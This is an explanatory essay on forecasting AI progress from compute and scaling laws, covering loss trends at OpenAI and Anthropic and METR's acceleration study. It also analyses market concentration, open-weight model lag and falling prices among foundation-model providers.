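In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of such runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Better chips and longer runs account for most of the difference. The leading companies have stopped publishing these figures, so the researchers estimated them from published papers, chip prices and reports about data centres.

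Better algorithms and data get more performance from each unit of compute, so forecasters use *effective compute*, which is the amount of compute multiplied by those gains.

| Step | Typical estimate | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Money to compute | Spending up 2.4 times a year, compute up 4 times | Estimated from outside, within perhaps a factor of two for any one model |
| Compute to effective compute | Gains of about 3 times a year | Estimates range from under 2 to 4 |
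| Effective compute to loss | A tenfold increase removes a third of the loss above the floor | Measured in experiments, but the floor is unknown |
| Loss to ability | None | Known only after a model exists |

When compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold. The refitted Chinchilla formula has a compute exponent of 0.178, so each year the loss above the floor falls to 12 to the power −0.178, or 0.64, of its previous value. If a model's loss were 0.30 above the floor, its successor's a year later would be 0.19 above it.

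The threefold gain in efficiency is the weakest number in that calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold per year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold by dividing the fall in the price of a given level of performance by the fall in hardware prices.

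The agreement offers limited reassurance, because one of the three estimates is a guess and the other two measure different things. Gundlach's figure measures the price of using a model, which can fall for reasons that don't help anyone train a better one. Patel and Han's experiments suggest a lower rate, with a 44-fold gain from six years of better data and model designs, or about 1.9 times a year. Threefold a year would have compounded to more than 700-fold. Some of the gap is probably real progress that shows up only in large models, but nobody has measured how much.

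### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to follow the whole chain is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. It estimates when it would become affordable to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used biology to set a range. A human brain that performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10²⁴ in its first 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). All the brains in the evolutionary history that led to humans performed roughly 10⁴¹. Her other estimates, most of them based on brain size and the scaling laws of the time, fell in between. She weighted each estimate, projected how fast spending would grow and chips and algorithms would improve, and got a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about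 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's compute is no guide to what an AI needs, since better algorithms can change the requirement by many orders of magnitude and nobody knows in advance which ones people will find. Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, replied that the method was meant only to put bounds on the date. He reasoned that if a research programme could solve the problem by brute force with as much compute as evolution used, the year when that much becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on the date.

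Cotra's 2020 projections of spending have held up well, but her projections of algorithmic progress have done poorly. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and outside estimates for the largest runs of that year are in the hundreds of millions. She also assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve only every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement about fivefold from 2020 to 2026, while halving every 8 months cuts it 512-fold. An error of that size means the necessary compute becomes affordable many years earlier, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast to about 2040.

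Yudkowsky's objection therefore had some force, although it would apply to any attempt to use compute to forecast when AI will arrive. Her anchors also spanned 17 orders of magnitude, so her forecast depended mostly on the weights she gave them.

### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether physical limits would stop the fourfold yearly growth in training compute. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which itself used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

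Power and chips were the tightest limits. A single campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and several sites working together could support a larger one. Chip factories could supply enough chips for a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run on this scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The study counted images, video and synthetic data as well as text, so developers who relied on public text alone could face a tighter data limit than it suggests. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP trains a model with 41 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens, more than twice Epoch's central estimate of the usable stock of public text.

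The study estimated how fast training compute could grow, and companies have not scaled as fast as that. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the middle of 2025, which matches Epoch's own estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and about 3.6 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The few figures available for 2026 are much lower. Mohri's team put the largest pretraining runs so far at about 5 × 10²⁶, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute of the models on its loss chart.

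Electricity does not explain the shortfall. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. A gigawatt can therefore power about 700,000 of them. If training uses 40 percent of their top speed, the chips perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days and 2.4 × 10²⁷ in a hundred days. Companies already have or are building sites of this size, and newer chips do more with the same power. Companies use most of their compute for other things, including experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users.

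Demand from users constrains AI training because chips that are serving customers cannot train models at the same time, although they bring in money for future training. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. He thought this could not last, partly because there was not enough compute to serve that many customers.

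Over a longer period, money limits scaling more than power does. If a training run costs $500 million and the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the equivalent run five years later costs about $40 billion. A few companies could pay that if revenue keeps up, but another five years would bring the cost to more than $3 trillion, so spending growth has to slow sometime in the 2030s even if AI is very profitable.

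*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, the model implies that each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. So if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, a horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would take 14 months to double. The model assumes there will be no *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

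### The slowdown dispute of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic had also been disappointed with their latest large models. Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling was giving way to one of discovery. In December he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there was only one internet to supply training data.

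Two long-standing sceptics thought the reports confirmed their views. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued that language models would not reach human-level intelligence at any scale, because predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world works. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a short post that there was no wall, and Amodei said he expected scaling to continue.

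OpenAI released Orion, its largest model at the time, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost many times more to use than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's much smaller reasoning models were better at mathematics. Within months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers. Many people took this as proof that scaling had stopped working.

Loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026 can be used to check the scaling-law forecast for GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the model's launch that each half-step in the version number stood for roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Under the scaling law, ten times the compute should remove about a third of the loss above the floor. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the floor can be no higher than 0.732, because OpenAI now has a model with that loss. The scaling law therefore predicts a loss of 0.85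 or less for GPT-4.5. Its actual loss was 0.876, so it achieved at most about half the expected gain.

The shortfall may have innocent explanations. Hoffmann's team measured the exponent on general text, while OpenAI's test uses computer code, and the change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may have made the later models look worse. Karpathy's factor of ten was also approximate. Still, the calculation doesn't support the view that everything had gone to plan.

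The sceptics were wrong about what would follow, because ability rose faster than before while pretraining loss hardly moved. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. It also found that since the first reasoning models came out that September, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Pretraining has since recovered too. Raschka, who maintained through 2025 that it was "not plateauing, but it's boring", sees OpenAI's figures as confirming that view.

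Loss curves can't settle Yann LeCun's claim that scaling up language models won't produce human-level intelligence, because that claim is about more than loss. Gary Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall looks wrong, though, because later models solved open problems in mathematics.

In these years it was also hard to pick the right curve, even for ability alone. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of its records and checked how well they predicted the later part. On the three measures that sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. But several curves that keep bending upwards did about as well, including one that goes to infinity at a fixed date. These three measures are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning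 works best, so they may overstate progress elsewhere.

### The bend in OpenAI's losses

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to loss against release date for the 13 models whose losses OpenAI had published. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

OpenAI attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

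The forum commenter gw (2026) offers a more deflationary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, as industry analysts had long reported, and fixed the problem around March 2026. Around then, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research arriving at once. The company could apply all that research together, on much more compute than its earlier models had needed. The steep line would then reflect a one-time catch-up. The commenter does not insist that this is true but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

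As thezvi points out, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses though they came out more than a year apart, which supports the catch-up account. OpenAI had therefore reached that level in early 2025 with a model too expensive to keep selling, and then went back to smaller ones. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best loss fell from 0.876 to 0.761 in about 21 months, or 0.066 a year. That is three times the old rate but less than half the new one.

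Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the bend in the chart, where loss starts to fall faster, is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. The change of tokenizer could explain part of the bend. If the newer tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5 percent, or 0.045, with no change in the model. That is as much as two years of progress at the old rate, so the chart could be missing a real decline in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This would make the early line too flat without changing the slope of the later line, provided that the models since GPT-4o share a tokenizer.

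Anthropic's curve is better evidence that something real happened, since it comes from different text and different models. Kaplan's published losses were flat across three Claude Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025. Between the internal models of August and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225, about 5.5 percent in three months, or about 20 percent a year. OpenAI's new slope of 0.156 a year is also about 20 percent of its loss of around 0.8. Percentages are fairer to compare than differences because a change of tokenizer multiplies every loss by about the same factor. With so few models, the match could easily be a coincidence, but a fault in OpenAI's test is unlikely to explain the whole bend, because both companies' losses were flat and then fell at similar rates.

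Researchers would need to know how much compute went into training each model to tell the remaining explanations apart. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same line as the earlier ones, OpenAI simply used more compute, and if they lie below it, OpenAI got more out of each operation.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

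METR was able to examine that question directly at Anthropic, which gave it internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after an 11-week investigation that included about 15 interviews.

According to the conclusions quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's scores on its version of the capabilities index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's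 use of AI in its own research, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

A forecast based on compute would have missed this acceleration. Forecasters often assume that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose it does, and that compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in compute, effective compute would have to grow about 112-fold a year, and efficiency 28-fold. Even the low end of METR's interval, 1.5, would require a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. Either algorithms are improving faster than anyone had estimated, or the index also depends on things that effective compute leaves out, such as better reinforcement learning. The second explanation is more plausible, given the scores of o1 and o3.

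Whitfill and colleagues' model has the same problem. It ties progress in algorithms to spending on compute, so it can't explain a year in which AI abilities improve faster but compute growth does not speed up.

Several things weaken the finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Sam McCandlish acknowledged this but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap. Staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR finds such answers hard to interpret, with good reason. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them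 19 percent slower.

The evidence for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the underlying rate did not change.

Public records of algorithmic progress don't yet show a speedup. In August 2026, METR (2026) collected the record results over time on seven optimisation problems, including the chess program Stockfish, text compression, and nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Progress did not clearly accelerate on any of them, although language models had contributed to the records for nanoGPT and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The nanoGPT contest is the closest public counterpart to pretraining research, but it uses a tiny model that volunteers have already tuned heavily, and it doesn't include companies' best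 methods.

Forecasters disagree about where this leads. thezvi calculates that Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Cotra, whose median forecast for transformative AI was once 2050, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the level of acceleration that its safety policy calls dramatic. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, but it is not confident and changed its mind several times during the study.

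The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such forecasts start from the wrong measurements, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark and real work is messier. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI, Naam finds that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than the benchmark charts imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart. This does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns well-specified tasks. But anyone who converts a benchmark score into a date for automating research is assuming that the length of task AI can complete grows in step on benchmarks and in real work.

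### How long from 0.76 to 0.70?

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast date depends almost entirely on which trend a forecaster extends from GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026 with a loss of about 0.76.

| Trend | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | August 2029 |
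| Best loss, GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.066 | 11 months | October 2027 |
| METR's line after February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | April 2027 |

All three lines fit real data, and the choice between them depends on why the loss trend got steeper. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep line will flatten once the backlog of research runs out. If AI is speeding up the research, the line could get even steeper.

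A scaling law lets us ask how much compute is needed instead of how much time, which is easier to answer if the floor is known. The next table shows how much effective compute must increase to go from 0.76 to 0.70 for several possible floors, and how long that takes if effective compute grows fourfold or 12-fold a year. It uses the refitted Chinchilla exponent for compute, 0.178, and assumes that this exponent applies to OpenAI's code.

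| Floor | Effective compute needed | Time at 4 times a year | Time at 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 0.50 | 4.4 times | 13 months | 7 months |
| 0.60 | 14 times | 23 months | 13 months |
| 0.65 | 84 times | 38 months | 21 months |

With a low floor, the law gives a date close to the steep line's. With a floor of 0.65, the same reduction takes 84 times the effective compute and two to three years. OpenAI's published figures don't rule out any of these floors.

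Once a developer has fitted the law and its floor to its own smaller runs, it can estimate how much compute its next model needs to reach 0.70. It also knows how much compute it has, so its forecast is fairly reliable a few months ahead. An outsider knows neither the floor nor the developer's compute, and even the developer cannot use the law to predict how quickly its researchers or AI models will find better methods.

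Release dates add further uncertainty because METR's lines are based on when each model became public. OpenAI already had an internal model with a loss of 0.732 in November, about two months ahead of the steep line. At that line's rate, the company could have a model at 0.70 by early February 2027, but the public wouldn't know until OpenAI released it or published the number.

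## Why are so many applications built on a few models?

Only a handful of companies can afford to train the best models, but many more sell products that run on them. Adapting a general model to a particular job costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, and a provider with many customers can spread the training cost among them. In 2023, some economists expected these costs to leave one or two companies in control. Since then, several companies have caught up with the one that led at the time, and the price of a given ability has fallen sharply.

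### Adapting one model to many jobs

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write *instructions*, text that the builder's software puts before every user message. The instructions might tell the model to discuss only gardening, or to reply in Welsh. A builder can edit them in minutes without changing the model's parameters.

With *retrieval*, the software first searches the builder's own documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from a contract or price list that was not in its training data. *Tools* are programs that the model can call. The model writes a request, such as a database query, the builder's software runs it, and the model reads the result before continuing.

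*Fine-tuning* changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, list its main costs as staff time, payments to people who rate the model's answers, and compute, and they put the total far below the cost of pretraining. An application's builder usually supplies the examples and often already has them. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own treatment records, whereas a model provider that wanted to sell health care would have to acquire such data.

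*Distillation* trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model costs less to run and may fit on a laptop. Companies told the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), that many uses don't need the full ability of the largest models. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) gives the example of Orca-Math, a mathematics model that Microsoft made by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

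| Method | What the builder controls | What comes with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task, the tone and the stated limits | All knowledge and skill, and how reliably the model follows instructions |
| Retrieval | The documents and the search | How well the model reads the passages |
| Tools | Which programs the model can call, and what those programs may change | When the model calls them, and how it copes with errors |
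| Fine-tuning | The examples, and through them style and specialist skill | Most of what the model learned in pretraining |
| Distillation | The small model's size, its training text and where it runs | Whatever the large model got right or wrong in its outputs |

### One product from chip to user

Suppose a 12-person company called Lodger sells an assistant to housing associations. A tenant types "Can I keep a dog in my flat?" Lodger's software finds the clause on pets in the tenant's lease, adds two pages of instructions, and sends everything to a model over the internet. The question is about ten tokens long, but the model reads 3,000 tokens in all and writes a 150-token reply. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the reply costs Lodger just under 2 cents. Half a million questions a year would cost about $9,400.

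Several companies helped produce that reply. Nvidia or another chip designer supplied the processors. A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft installed them in a data centre and rents them out. The provider trained the model on rented chips and now runs it for anyone with an account. Lodger wrote the model's instructions, stores the leases, and screens replies before the tenant sees them. The housing association pays Lodger, and the tenant may never learn which model wrote the reply.

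Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add two more roles to this chain. Data suppliers sell or license the text and records that models train on, and intermediaries offer services such as labelling data or monitoring a model in use. One company can fill several roles. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own products.

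If the assistant wrongly tells the tenant that dogs are allowed, the cause may be a missing lease or a badly worded instruction, which Lodger can correct the same day. If the model misread the clause, Lodger can only work around the problem or switch to another model, because the parameters belong to the provider. Lodger could control the parameters by renting chips and running an open-weight model itself, but it would then have to keep the service running.

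### The average cost of a shared model

Suppose a provider spends $1 billion to train a model that customers will use for one year, and then $50,000 on compute to serve each application built on it. (Both figures are invented.)

| Applications | Training cost per application | Serving cost per application | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $50,000 | $100.05 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $50,000 | $1.05 million |
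| 10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Hardly any builder could pay the average cost if only 10 applications shared the model, but with 10,000 it is about the cost of one or two employees. A provider with 10,000 applications can also break even at a seventh of the price that a rival with 1,000 must charge. Economists call a market a *natural monopoly* when one producer can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Two providers with equally good models and 5,000 applications each would spend $2 billion on training instead of $1 billion, and their average cost per application would be $250,000 instead of $150,000.

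If customers see the two models as interchangeable, however, each provider gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $50,000, the cost of serving one more application. The price falls towards that level, and neither provider recovers its billion. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. High training costs can therefore lead to a monopoly or a price war, depending largely on how different the models are and how easily customers can switch.

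Learning from users could make the models differ more. Conversations with a chatbot can become training data, so the most popular product may improve the fastest. Vipra and Korinek judged in 2023 that this effect was still minor compared with the savings from scale. Learning from users may also benefit the company that builds an application more than the company that provides the model. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh Patel describes how a company that sells a programming assistant can record the code that a user finally accepts, then train its own model with reinforcement learning by rewarding outputs that resemble that code. The provider of the original model may not know which version the user kept.

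### The case that the market will concentrate

Vipra and Korinek, writing when GPT-4 had a clear lead, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. A provider saves by serving many industries with one general model, which can both plan holidays and check computer code. Newcomers also needed scarce chips, data and researchers, and the leading companies had stopped publishing how they built their models. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training costs less and more engineers have the necessary skills.

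Vipra and Korinek worried most that a dominant provider would extend its power into applications. For example, a provider that sold its own assistant for tenants could charge Lodger more or give it a worse model. They proposed watching for this and, if the market did concentrate, regulating the leading providers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on quality and equal access. They also saw an advantage in concentration, since companies under less competitive pressure might release models more carefully.

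The CMA focused on companies that already dominated digital markets. It opened a review of foundation models in May 2023, and by April 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that curiosity had turned into "real concerns". The CMA had found more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that such companies could withhold chips or data from rivals, steer users of their existing products towards their own models, or use partnerships to strengthen positions they already held.

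The CMA's technical report also cites a Stanford count of more than 330 foundation models worldwide, over 120 of them released in the previous six months or so. This count is compatible with the CMA's concern, because hundreds of developers can still depend on the same few companies for chips and customers. The regulator has moved slowly since. In July 2025 it finished an investigation of cloud services and recommended using its new digital-markets powers on that sector next. Mondaq's *UK Antitrust And Merger Control* (2026) noted at the start of 2026 that no such case had followed.

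### Who supplies the leading models?

GPT-4's lead did not last. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In blind comparisons, users would prefer the top-ranked model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 percent in under 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra described pricing as close to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until prices approach the cost of production. They still warned that the market might later tip towards one company.

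In a May 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, leading models from four American companies scored within about four points of one another on its capabilities index.

| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, open-weight | 151.6 |

The uncertainty on each score is wider than the gaps between the American models, so their order means little. The gap was also small in the scores that Anthropic published in December, with its best released model three points ahead of OpenAI's. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. The frontier market therefore has few suppliers, as Vipra and Korinek expected, but no clear leader.

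Market share depends heavily on how it is measured. According to the newsletter Technically, Chinese open-weight models have gone from a negligible share to a majority of the tokens processed by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one connection. Yet the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare and switch models easily, so it probably overstates the share of cheap open models in the whole market. Revenue understates their share, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own chips pays the model's developer nothing.

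### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model limits what a closed provider can charge, because anyone with enough chips can offer it. The sooner an open-weight model matches a closed one, the tighter the limit. This delay is usually measured as the *lag*, the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a broad judgement of the whole period.

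| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
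| Interconnects | Overall ability | 6–18 |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. By that measure, open models lag by closer to eight months than four. The lag used to be longer. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo was released. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in about seven months.

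A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability, especially when progress speeds up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier. By then the closed model Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

Catching up with a leading model costs less than building it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If both estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute. Some of that saving came from better methods, and some may have come from distillation.

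Patel thinks distillation is the main reason that laggards keep up. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he argues that better data drives most progress, and that a rival can extract data from a public model far more easily than it can copy training methods. He calculates that if a trillion tokens of output were enough, they would cost $25 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The trillion is hypothetical, but even ten times as much would cost less than a leading training run. Providers have started to hide their models' written reasoning, but Patel doubts this will prevent distillation, because a customer can ask the model to reason in its visible answer, and because programming assistants often do their work on the customer's computer.

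Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers could pull ahead again because they may be able to run reinforcement learning directly on their users' feedback. It predicts that open models will instead win a growing share of repetitive, automated work.

### The falling price of a given ability

Open-weight rivals are only one source of pressure on prices. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that price has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one example from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science in January 2025, at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than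 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Earlier estimates varied far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

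Falling prices make it harder for a provider to recover a fixed cost. If it must cut its price by 47 percent every quarter to keep its customers, and they use the model as much as before, the model's total revenue will be about 2.1 times its first-quarter revenue. To recover $1 billion, the model would have to earn $470 million in its first quarter, even if serving customers cost nothing. For revenue to stay level, use would have to nearly double every quarter.

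In response to Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. Another reader, Mira, noted that finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, which are unlikely to get cheaper as quickly. In the Lodger example, the model's reply costs 2 cents, but having a member of staff check it for one minute costs many times more. Roodman and Bye say that their figures are not exact.

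### Do customers switch?

Good figures on how quickly customers switch to better models are scarce, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that customers have little reason for loyalty when something better and cheaper is always weeks or months away. Developers who adapt open models do switch quickly. According to a count that Technically cites, Meta's Llama fell from about 40 percent of new models made from existing ones in late 2023 to about 10 percent in March 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen family reached 70 percent. The leader changed in little more than two years, but Qwen now has a larger share than Llama had.

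Consumers seem to switch providers more slowly. Korinek and Vipra observed in late 2024 that OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, although its rivals' models were about as good.

For a builder, the cost of switching depends on how it adapted the model. Lodger can take its leases and its search software to any provider. It would have to reword its instructions and check a few hundred sample questions again, because another model will respond to the same words differently. If Lodger had fine-tuned a closed model, it would have to start again, since the changed parameters stay on the provider's computers. Hopkins and colleagues warn that products built around one model's quirks can be costly to move, and that providers reinforce this by bundling in their own developer tools. (What happens to such products when a provider changes or withdraws the model is a separate question.)

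### Models, compute and applications

The market for AI models is concentrated, but this concentration is unstable. A few companies supply the best models, though several of these are close substitutes, and many suppliers offer models as good as last year's best at low prices. Adoption of open models is also concentrated, even though they are free to download. However, developers have already switched from one favourite to another.

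The evidence of lasting concentration is strongest for compute. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that three companies that train leading models, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. Many developers rent compute from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which also sell AI models or products.

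A shortage of chips also weakens price competition. In the example of two identical providers, each cut its price to win the other's customers, but a provider with no spare chips could not serve those customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, prices could stay above cost even when models are interchangeable.

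The evidence is thinnest for applications. It is easy to start a company like Lodger, and nobody has shown that a few products dominate most fields. The known risk is control over how users find products, because a company with an equally good model could still lose if people rarely see its product. Britain's competition rules will require choice screens, which let people pick a search service other than Google's. Koopman (2026), in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*, reported in September that ChatGPT and other AI assistants will not be guaranteed a place on them.

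In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, the economist Joshua Gans divides the market differently, into training data, the data a user supplies when asking for a prediction, and the predictions themselves. By that division, Lodger has little power over the model, but it has leases in its care that the provider lacks.

### A lasting lead or a cheap commodity?

In May 2023, a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant protection from competitors. The economists Vipra and Korinek wrote partly to rebut it. The memo has proved more accurate about how little protection any single model gives, but Vipra and Korinek have proved more accurate about the cost of staying at the frontier. Epoch AI's review of 2025 similarly found that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year or less. A company therefore has to keep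 improving its models to hold its position, or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

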